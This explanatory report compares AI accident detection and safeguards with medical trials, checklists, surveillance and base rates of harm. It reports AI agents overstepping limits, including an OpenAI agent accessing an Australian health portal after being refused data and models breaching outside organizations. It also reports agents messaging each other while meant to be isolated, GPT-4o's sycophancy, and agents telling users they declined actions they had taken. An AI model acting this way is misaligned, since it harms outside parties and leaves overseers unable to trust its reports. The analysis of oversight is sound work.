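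The cause was also hard to foresee. OpenAI had made several changes that each seemed beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This explanation is tentative, since OpenAI published it within a week of the reversal.

OpenAI probably found the problem so quickly because the flattery was extreme. A version that agreed with people only slightly more often might well have passed the same tests and given users little reason to complain. Nobody knows how many people made bad decisions with the model's encouragement. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. If one in 100,000 of them had made a serious mistake they would otherwise have avoided, 5,000 people would have been harmed, and restoring the old version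 would not have undone their mistakes.

### Access to outside systems in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally, and its task was to research spending on medicines.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and messages released to the Australian parliament. The access took place on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security staff had recorded it by August 12, 54 days later. On September 10, after another 29 days, they emailed an address for tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agency's staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness in the portal on September 15.

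OpenAI discovered its agent's access to an Australian government health portal partly by luck, while reviewing billions of earlier runs. It began that review only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and without the attack, the access might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Services Australia had not noticed it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

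From August, OpenAI could try to stop its agents from doing the same thing again. But only Services Australia could repair the portal, and it did not learn of the weakness until 84 days after the access. In the meantime, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

OpenAI's first notice was also incomplete. It said the company had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or keys for getting into a system). But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company as listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI's public apology on September 28, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), acknowledged that the company should have handled its response better.

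More recent reports suggest the delay can be much shorter. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to tell the government of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). This is only one case, and the evidence comes from the company itself. In November, an Australian government review recommended compulsory incident reports within set time limits, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The government accepted the recommendations but did not say what the limits would be.

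According to Sibenco, Anthropic also disclosed on July 30, 2026, that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organizations after tests gave them internet access by mistake. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the misconfigured tests to April, so disclosure came about three to four months after the first incident. Anthropic must have discovered the problem somewhat before disclosing it, so this is an upper limit on the detection time.

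### Honest mistakes and disputed motives

The CrowdStrike failure was clearly a human mistake, since a faulty file has no motives. OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update also looks like a good-faith error by people who trusted the wrong evidence. The model's flattery is harder to classify. The model was behaving as its training had rewarded, rather than misreading a particular request, and Shah and colleagues might count that as misalignment.

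Of the two agent cases, Anthropic's looks more like an honest misreading. A model in a cybersecurity test may reasonably assume that any system it can reach is part of the test, and the people who set up these tests had made a mistake. That would not excuse a model that recognized a real company's system and carried on. The model's written reasoning might show whether it did so.

People dispute what the OpenAI agent was doing in Australia. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Albanese's remark that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model had difficulty obtaining the information and then took unauthorized actions, which the company had not intended.

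Both descriptions could be true. The agent may have treated the obstacle as a technical fault, like a page that fails to load, or it may have understood that the data was off limits and continued anyway. OpenAI's intentions don't show which happened, because a company can intend no harm while its agent knowingly breaks a rule. Infobae reports that the agent had already been refused certain data, which makes it less likely that it was completely unaware of the restriction. Rerunning the task with an explicit ban on the non-public data, like the test suggested for the storage accident, might show whether the agent had misunderstood the limits of its task.

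An AI agent's motive affects how to correct it, but not necessarily how long the harm goes undetected. An honest mistake can stay hidden for months if nobody checks the logs, though an agent that deliberately hid its actions could extend the delay.

### Delays in AI, medicine and industry

| Case | Time to detection | Time from detection to correction |
|---|---|---|
| **CrowdStrike update** | Less than 78 minutes | Reversed within the same 78 minutes; computers repaired over about ten days |
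| **GPT-4o update** | About 3 days | Up to 2 days |
| **OpenAI agent and Medicare portal** | 54 days | Another 29 days before OpenAI told the government |
| **Anthropic's misconfigured tests** | At most about 4 months | Included in the first figure |
| **Flecainide and encainide after heart attacks** | About 3 years, from 1986 to 1989 | About a year for sales to collapse |
| **CFCs** | About 44 years, from 1930 to the warning of 1974 | 13 years to a treaty, then decades to phase them out |

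The delays for AI are much shorter, but an AI system can make more decisions in the same time. A doctor who makes 20 decisions a day makes about 22,000 in three years. The model in the opening example, at a million a day, makes that many in 32 minutes. All the doctors who prescribed the heart drugs are a fairer comparison, but even together they did not make a million such decisions a day.

The table is also biased toward AI faults that came to light quickly. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so by late 2026 no fault in it could have gone undetected for much more than four years. If it has an effect on users that will take 20 years to discover, that effect can't be in the table yet. The short delays are good evidence that companies can detect some faults quickly, but very weak evidence about how long the typical fault lasts.

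### Which AI harms are quick to appear

People usually discover harm quickly if it happens soon after the error, is easy to trace to the AI system and affects someone who can complain, such as an unpaid supplier. The system's developer may still be slow to respond, but it has something to investigate.

People are much less likely to complain about errors that give them what they want. Suppose a model that decides housing benefit applications wrongly refuses 500 and wrongly approves 500 each month. Many of the people it refuses will appeal, but hardly anyone will complain about money they should not have received. If the office corrects only the errors it hears about, it may stop the wrong refusals while the wrong approvals continue or increase.

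Harm can also take a long time to detect if it looks like ordinary bad luck. Suppose a model tells people that a certain kind of cough is harmless, and a few of them turn out to have lung cancer. Months may pass before each diagnosis, and the patients' families will probably blame the cancer rather than the advice. Unlike someone wrongly denied a benefit, who can appeal the decision, a patient wrongly reassured by the model does not know that anything has gone wrong.

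Large numbers of users can help researchers detect small effects, but they don't make the harm appear sooner. Detecting a harm as small as that of steroids in the CRASH trial takes about 4,800 patients. An AI system that advised on 4,800 patients a day could supply enough cases in one day if it recommended steroids for a random half of them. The researchers would still have to wait two weeks to count the deaths. If the system kept giving the same advice meanwhile, it would affect more than 67,000 further patients.

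A software security flaw can be both correlated and slow to appear. Suppose a coding model often writes the same subtle flaw into programs that otherwise work. The programs pass their tests, so neither the programmers nor their customers complain. Two years later an attacker finds the flaw and uses it against thousands of companies in one night. The developer can correct the model the next morning, but each company still has to find and repair the code the model already wrote.

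## Safeguards against medical harm and how far they transfer to AI agents

Finding a fault quickly limits the damage, but someone still suffers the first errors. Medicine therefore also has safeguards meant to prevent harm or keep it small, from the first test of a drug to the decision to leave a patient untreated. Most have a counterpart in AI, but the evidence for them varies widely, and some depend on conditions that AI agents do not meet.

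### Staged trials and stopping rules

Drug developers usually test a new drug on a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred patients, then thousands in randomized trials, so that an unexpected danger harms few people. These stages limit harm only if researchers also wait between doses to see the effects. In March 2006, researchers in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men about ten minutes apart. By the time the first complained of a headache, the last had received the drug. All six developed organ failure but survived. European guidelines now advise researchers to treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the others.

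In large trials, an independent board checks the results at intervals, as in CAST. Frequent checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If a board compares two identical treatments five times at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once. Boards therefore agree on a stricter rule beforehand, for instance to stop only if chance would produce so large a difference less than once in 1,000 times. Stopping early for benefit also tends to exaggerate a treatment's effect. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared trials that stopped early with similar ones that ran to completion. On average, a treatment that really cut a risk by 20% would have seemed to cut it by about 43% in the trials that stopped early.

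The AI counterpart is a staged release. CrowdStrike sent its faulty file to all its customers at once, and afterwards promised to send such files to a small group first. If only 1% of the 8.5 million affected machines had received the file in those 78 minutes, 85,000 would have crashed. Developers can also use a randomized holdout, which keeps a random group of users on the old version for comparison.

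A small first stage can miss rare harm. If n tasks pass without a serious accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 3,000 tasks, that is about one in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 accidents a day at a million tasks a day. A short first stage also misses harm that develops slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes a release to a limited set of organizations first and to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". A few days is long enough to notice a crash but not a gradual loss of skill.

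Drug trials also assume that one patient's reaction does not depend on how many others take the drug. AI agents can affect one another, so a trial with ten agents might not show how a much larger number would behave. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files around the time of the Hugging Face attack.

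### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported OpenAI's statement about the September pause. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved a release.

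| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August 18** | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| **August 18** | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until August 28 |
| **August 31** | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
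| **By September 25** | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |
| **September 28** | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

The pauses were expensive, which suggests the companies took the incidents seriously. But unlike when a drug trial ends early, the companies decided without outside oversight, and an outsider can't check a standard like "confident". A trial's sponsor usually makes the final decision too, since the board only recommends stopping, but a sponsor that refused would have to explain itself to regulators.

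The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to the medical model, because OpenAI's own tests had found that the system did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. OpenAI does set some thresholds in advance. On September 1, it announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It restricted access to the cybersecurity capabilities and released the model two days later.

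On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would resemble a monitoring board only if they saw results as they came in and could have work stopped under rules agreed in advance.

All of these measures are voluntary, as is the accord on internal controls and outside auditors that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29. Companies can withdraw voluntary promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

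### Surveillance after approval

Because trials miss rare and late harms, regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examines how well this worked for drugs withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of the harm to the first withdrawal was six years, and the delay did not shorten consistently over the decades. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

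When the first report of a real danger arrives, it looks like the many reports that turn out to be coincidences, which makes a six-year delay easier to excuse. In 72% of cases, the evidence for withdrawing a drug was individual case reports, so regulators often acted without proof. The study also includes only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so it can't show how many dangerous ones are still on sale.

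AI companies can monitor their systems much more closely than regulators can monitor drugs, since they may have a log of every action. But a drug remains the same molecule for decades, while a company can update a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Reports of harm are therefore of little use unless they record the model's version. After a six-year delay, the model responsible would no longer be in use, except for any downloaded copies, which could remain in use after the company withdrew it, just as a drug banned in one country may still be sold in another.

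### Checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

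Four countries had already set up nationwide surgical checklist programs when the study's results came out, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). The senior author, Atul Gawande, said there should be "no time wasted" in introducing the checklists. But the study had no control group, so the measured effect of the checklist included the effects of anything else that improved in those months.

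Ontario provided a much larger test when it required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 100,000 operations before the change with a similar number after it, at 101 hospitals. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. If the checklist had worked as well as in the first study, the death rate would have fallen to about 0.38%. The results do not rule out a reduction in deaths of up to a fifth.

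One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Nearly all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, who had worked on the Harvard study of medical injuries, doubted such figures in an editorial. Another explanation is that Ontario's patients had less to gain, because 61% had day surgery. But deaths did not fall significantly among patients who stayed in the hospital either (1.71% to 1.58%). In a commentary published by Longwoods, leaders of Canada's checklist campaign, who knew the program well but had a stake in its success, objected to the study's method and worried that it would harm patients.

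Later results are just as mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies and found inconsistent improvement. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a Scottish study in which surgical deaths fell by 36.6%, with no similar trend among other patients, but the checklist was part of a wider safety program. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the fall in deaths could have been chance. The checklist probably helps when it changes what a team does, but requiring it does not ensure that change.

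For an AI agent, the equivalent is a list of checks to complete before a risky action. Agents can also report a check they never made, though not out of boredom. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, agents sometimes took an action and then told the user they had declined. Software should therefore enforce the checks where possible. For example, a deletion tool could stay locked until the log shows that the agent has searched other systems for scheduled jobs that use the files. Like a surgical checklist, these checks protect only against dangers somebody has already thought of.

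### Infection bundles

A bundle is a short list of measures that staff always carry out together. To prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins, they clean the skin with chlorhexidine, cover the patient with sterile drapes, avoid veins in the groin where possible and remove the catheter as soon as they can.

*An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reports on such a program at 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, but this study had no control group either.

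More than 200 English units then tried to match the result. In *'Matching Michigan'*, Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2012) brought groups of units into the program at different times, which helps separate its effect from a general trend. Infections fell by about 60% in adult units, though *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that units varied widely in how they detected and reported them. The fall did not speed up after staff received the training, and infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care also fell, so *'Matching Michigan'* concludes that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend. Bion told Infection Control Today that England also had less to gain because it started from about half of Michigan's initial rate.

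According to *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections*, a Spanish program in 192 units halved the risk of these infections in 18 months. The measures very likely prevent infections, but it is less clear how much the campaigns helped get staff to use them.

A bundle for AI agents might consist of narrow permissions, a tested backup and a trial run on a copy of the data. If a company adopted it and accidents fell by half in a year when the company also switched to a better model, it could not tell which change was responsible, the same difficulty the English hospitals had. The company would also need a reliable accident rate to begin with, and there is no laboratory test for harm by an agent as there is for an infection.

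### Case review

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review individual cases that went badly and discuss what to change, without assigning blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, September 2026) proposed the same for AI tools that clinicians use. Staff would report an error or near miss and save what the AI system was asked and what it answered. A panel would then reconstruct the event, classify it in four steps and put someone in charge of the correction.

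One of their examples concerns methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients take once a week and that can kill if taken daily.

| Step | The methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Incomplete records, and a pill bottle that said "daily" |
| **Mechanism** | The model trusted the bottle and missed a well-known danger |
| **Effect on care** | It recommended refilling the daily dose |
| **Correction** | Software that checks the frequency, and a pharmacist's review |

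Two reviewers classified five cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. Their agreement is weak evidence because the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's four authors, and because they wrote descriptions rather than choosing from a fixed list. The cases were also illustrations made by prompting commercial models, not accidents involving real patients. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the method in practice.

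A panel can ask a surgeon what she was thinking, but it may not be able to find out which version of a model gave the advice, or to reproduce the answer. Mui and colleagues sensibly suggest recording missing logs as a weakness to correct. They also suggest that hospitals share anonymous cases, which matters more for AI than for surgery because hospitals that use the same model are prone to correlated errors.

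### Consent and approval prompts

Before an operation, a doctor explains the risks and asks the patient's permission. Consent mainly protects the patient's right to decide, but good information can also prevent unwanted treatment. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey et al., 2017) reviewed 105 trials of leaflets, videos and other aids. Patients who used the aids understood their options better, and about 14% fewer chose major elective surgery, though that difference was on the edge of statistical significance.

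Many AI agents similarly ask for approval before they run a command or send a message. But a patient decides about surgery a few times in her life, while a person supervising an agent may get 100 requests a day. If one request in 5,000 is dangerous, the supervisor will see one about every 50 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

Hospitals have had this problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these warnings. Many overrides are correct because the warning does not apply to the patient. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues judged about half of a sample of overrides appropriate and the rest inappropriate.

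Habituation, the tendency to stop responding to something repeated, only partly explains alert fatigue. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that the more reminders doctors received, especially repeats for the same patient, the less likely they were to accept one. But their response to a new alert did not decline over the following months. This suggests that fewer and more informative requests would help.

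Users of AI agents also seem to tire of approving every action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), new users of its programming agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some may have switched from approving each action to supervising the agent as it worked.

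A company could measure whether its staff read the requests by occasionally inserting a harmless fake one that they should refuse. Even someone who reads carefully, though, can approve only on their own behalf. The administrator in the storage accident could have approved the deletion, but nobody asked the auditors, who bore the loss.

### Watchful waiting and reversible actions

Watchful waiting means monitoring a disease and treating it only if it gets worse. The British ProtecT trial randomly assigned 1,643 men with early prostate cancer to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Hamdy and colleagues reported the results in *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (2023).

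| After 15 years | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Died of prostate cancer** | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| **Cancer had spread to other parts of the body** | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

The death rates did not differ significantly, and many of the monitored men avoided surgery and its side effects, such as incontinence. But their cancer spread about twice as often. Waiting still involved regular tests, and about 60% of these men eventually had surgery or radiotherapy.

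An agent can do something similar by taking a reversible action first, such as moving old backups to a cheaper disk and deleting them later. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the loss. The auditors noticed after three weeks, so a 30-day delay would have saved the backups. But the auditors read the backups only once a quarter, and if the agent had acted the day after a check, they would have taken three months to notice.

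This safeguard does not work for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or revealing a password. Several reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible one, as when one agent moves the backups to a temporary disk and another then wipes all temporary disks. Some faults, like tumors, also get worse while everyone waits. A company that leaves a security flaw open for a month to study the repair may be attacked in the meantime.

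### Safeguards that do harm

In Mui and colleagues' second case, an AI system recommended a common antibiotic to a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner. Together the two drugs can cause serious bleeding, so Mui and colleagues propose, among other corrections, an automatic check for the combination. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) had already tested a strict version of such a check, which blocked the order almost completely, in a randomized trial. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

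Safety instructions for AI might also do harm. Fukui tested this in simulations of ten AI characters in a residential facility, where events become increasingly coercive and sexual. Some, all or none of the characters received a paragraph in English telling them to refuse harmful acts and protect the vulnerable. He then scored each conversation by counting certain features:

pathology index = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual words) − z(protective words)

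In 150 runs of Llama 3.3 70B, giving all ten characters the instruction lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. Fukui then tried 16 languages in 1,174 runs. The index clearly fell in eight of them. In the other eight it rose in the first comparison, but the rise over all the runs was small enough to be chance. In a third experiment, he added an instruction to address individuals by name, meant to help the characters confront wrongdoing. The index got worse in both English and Japanese.

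The Japanese result is much less reliable than it sounds. Fukui did not register his predictions for that first experiment in advance, and the reversal did not appear in either of the other two models he tried. The instruction was always in English, so the Japanese-speaking characters may simply have handled a foreign-language instruction badly.

The index is also a poor measure of harm. The difference between the two groups of languages came entirely from "private thoughts", which the software identified by parentheses or asterisks. The index may also count a character as using sexual words when the character names a sexual demand to object to it. On a more direct measure, the instruction seems to have helped even in Japanese. When the scenario demanded silence, the refusal rate was 74% with the instruction and 52% without it.

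Fukui reports that a second index, which he calls dissociation, rose in 15 of the 16 languages. But this index goes up when characters use more protective words and fewer sexual ones, which is what the instruction was supposed to achieve, so a high score could mean that the instruction worked. His experiments are a good reason to test a safety instruction in every language and model it will be used with, but not good evidence that such instructions generally do harm.

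### Ranking the safeguards

The safeguards below are ordered by the strength of the evidence that they reduce harm in medicine. The order is partly a matter of judgment, especially in the middle. The strength of the medical evidence is a poor guide to how much anyone has tested the AI version of a safeguard, as the last column shows.

| Safeguard | Evidence in medicine | Evidence with AI |
|---|---|---|
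| **Randomized trials with independent monitoring** | Strong; exposed lethal treatments that doctors trusted | Trials of some tools, as in breast screening; rare for general-purpose agents |
| **Watchful waiting** | Strong for some diseases, from randomized trials | Little direct testing of reversible actions first |
| **Checklists** | One small randomized trial in favor; large studies conflict | Simulated tests of cautious instructions, with mixed results |
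| **Infection bundles** | Large falls in infection, but the cause is disputed | Individual measures are common; no good test of a package |
| **Surveillance after approval** | Finds real dangers, often years late | A few cases in which companies found faults within days or months |
| **Consent** | Trials show better understanding, with little evidence on injuries | Data on how people use approval prompts, not on harm prevented |
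| **Case review** | Long use, but little evidence on patients' outcomes | Five illustrative cases |

Some safeguards do not need a trial because, as with defibrillation, every step is visible. If an agent copies a file before deleting it, for example, an engineer can check that the copy opens and would survive the deletion. But approval prompts and safety instructions work only if a person or a model responds as the designer expects. A company could test these by randomly assigning them to some of its teams and counting the files lost and the work delayed in each group.

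## Whether the historical record overstates or understates the risk of AI accidents

How much a company should spend on safeguards depends on how often well-meant work does harm. Famous disasters are a poor guide to that rate, because people remember them for having gone wrong and tend to exaggerate their scale. For example, *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, says that a faulty security update stopped "a large fraction of the world's computers". This seems to refer to the CrowdStrike update, which by Microsoft's estimate affected less than 1% of Windows machines. Counts of everything that researchers tested over some period give a better estimate of the rate, though it depends heavily on the denominator.

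### How often trials contradict accepted medical practice

*A decade of reversal* (2013) covers every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reported a medical reversal, 138 (38%) reaffirmed the practice and 79 were inconclusive. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) added two other journals and later volumes of the first, and found 396 reversals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* similarly counts reversals in cancer journals.

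| Journals | Reversals | Share of all articles | Share of articles that tested a practice | Share of tests of established practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One general journal, 2001–2010** | 146 | 7% of 2,044 | 11% of 1,344 | 40% of 363 |
| **Three general journals, 2003–2017** | 396 | 6% of 7,036 | 13% of 3,017 | 24% of 1,644 |
| **Cancer journals, 2009–2018** | 64 | 1% of 5,592 | 4% of 1,542 | 13% of 495 |

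The last column is the most relevant, because it shows how often an accepted practice failed when tested. But many of the reversed practices on Herrera-Perez and colleagues' list were useless rather than dangerous. In one trial, 18 of 276 elderly people prescribed padded hip protectors broke a hip, compared with 20 of 285 who were not. Others were harmful. When ambulance crews used a machine to compress the chests of people whose hearts had stopped, 3.1% left the hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5% after compressions by hand.

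The counts also include some practices that may work. In a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, the death rate from breast cancer was 17% lower in the screened group, with a confidence interval from 34% lower to 4% higher. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list this as a reversal because the difference was not statistically significant, but the result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit. Systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of their 396 reversals. Counting only those would lower the share of established practices reversed from 24% to 13%.

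### Why tested practices are not a random sample

The shares in the last column probably overstate how much of accepted medicine fails, because researchers tend to test practices that somebody doubts and editors at leading journals prefer surprising results. Researchers rarely run a trial of something that works as obviously as defibrillation. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 practices and doctors doubt 100 of them. If 24 of the doubted practices and 27 of the other 900 don't work, trials of the doubted ones will find a failure rate of 24%, while the rate for the whole hospital is only about 5%.

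New treatments go through a similar selection. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, reviewed 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients. They used lists that recorded trials at or near their start, so that those with disappointing results would not be left out. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, and few did much better.

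Doctors are supposed to enroll patients in a trial only if they are unsure which treatment is better, so a new treatment that was almost certain to win would not get a trial. We would therefore expect a nearly even split between wins and losses however good medical researchers' judgment was, and the split doesn't show that they predict little better than chance. The sample is also less than 1% of all trials and excludes those that companies paid for.

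The result is still a useful warning for anyone who is unsure, because a plausible improvement then has almost an even chance of making things worse. An AI agent that changes the settings of 1,500 pumps because the new settings look slightly better may be in that position.

### Crime prevention programs

The share of social programs with detectable harm is much smaller. *When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) used 15 systematic reviews covering 574 studies with control groups. Of 645 measured effects on crime, 232 (36%) were good, 391 (61%) showed no clear difference and 22 (3.4%) were harmful. The 22 came from separate studies, so about one study in 26 found harm. No single famous case can distort this figure much, and the famous Cambridge-Somerville study was not in the sample.

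Harm appeared in two of seven studies of prison visits such as Scared Straight, five of 32 studies of military-style boot camps for offenders, and one of 53 studies of anti-bullying programs. Someone who knew only about Scared Straight would therefore overestimate how often the other programs do harm.

Chance could account for many of the 22 harmful effects. Welsh and Rocque counted an effect as harmful only if it was statistically significant. But even if none of the programs had done anything, about 2.5% of the effects, or 16 of 645, would have looked significantly harmful. Nineteen of the 22 studies did not assign people at random, so the participants may already have been more likely to offend than the comparison group.

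Other features of the evidence suggest that the true rate of harm is higher than 3.4%. Small studies can't detect small harms, so some of the 391 unclear results may reflect undetected harm. Fifteen of the 22 harmful results came from dissertations and unpublished government reports, so a researcher who read only journals would have missed about two-thirds of them.

### Harm that nobody measures

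Many medical practices and most decisions in business and government are never tested in a trial. Even when researchers test something, they often don't look for harm. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, examined 1,567 treatments that systematic reviews had compared with a placebo, usual care or no treatment. The reviews measured harms for only 577 of them (37%) and found statistically significant harm from 127. They seldom measured harms for treatments other than drugs.

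The 127 treatments counted as harmful are 8% of all the treatments but 22% of those for which anyone measured harm. The 8% is probably too low, since nobody knows how many of the 990 unmeasured treatments do harm. The 22% may be too high, because researchers are more likely to measure harm where they suspect it. Both figures would include a drug that saves lives but causes nausea, so neither is the share of treatments that do more harm than good.

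These rates are all per practice, not per patient, so they can't be compared directly with an AI agent's accident rate per task. The nearest equivalent in an agent is a default behavior that every copy shares, such as deleting old backups when a disk fills up. If an agent has 500 such defaults, a 3.8% rate means that 19 of them do net harm. Whether those 19 matter depends on how often the copies use them and what is at stake each time. Flecainide, for example, was one drug among thousands, but doctors gave it to a great many people.

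### False alarms

A history of disasters also leaves out warnings that came to nothing. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that people had called false alarms. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had regulated a suspected hazard as a precaution and later evidence showed that the regulation was unnecessary.

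Only four cases qualified as false alarms: the 1976 American campaign against swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. In each of the others, the hazard was real, the science was still unsettled, no government had acted on the alarm, or the dispute was about trading one risk for another.

This is good evidence that people use the phrase "false alarm" too freely, but much weaker evidence that false alarms are rare. Hansen and Tickner started from disputed cases rather than from all warnings, so 4 in 88 is not the share of warnings that prove false. Their criteria also exclude every mistaken warning that governments ignored. If scientists raised 1,000 warnings and governments ignored 900 that were mistaken, none of the 900 would count as false alarms.

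Responding to a false alarm can also cause iatrogenic harm. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can lead to paralysis, or about 400 cases in all.

### The case that AI is not so new

We could learn little about AI from even perfect base rates if its accidents had quite different causes. Kroll and colleagues argue that the causes are not very different. In their view, people usually knew about the hazards behind great disasters but failed to act on them because of money, haste or a dislike of bad news. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, found in a test that rising interest rates would endanger it. Its risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, losses on the bank's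 bonds set off the run that destroyed it.

Kroll and colleagues see the same conditions in AI companies. They argue that AI is familiar enough for work on its safety to build on safety science, the study of accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. As evidence that safety science applies to software, they cite how large internet companies keep their services running. Some set an "error budget", a limit on failures agreed in advance, and delay new features once they exceed it. This is a good precedent for reliability but a weaker one for safety, because a company loses money whenever its own service fails, while a mistake by its AI agent may harm someone else instead.

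The claim that people knew about the hazards is weaker than it looks, because after a disaster investigators can nearly always find somebody who gave a warning. To judge whether managers should have listened, we would also need to know how many similar warnings were not followed by an accident. If engineers raise 200 concerns about a spacecraft and one of them turns out to involve a fatal fault, managers who dismissed it may have been reckless, or they may have had no way to tell it from the other 199.

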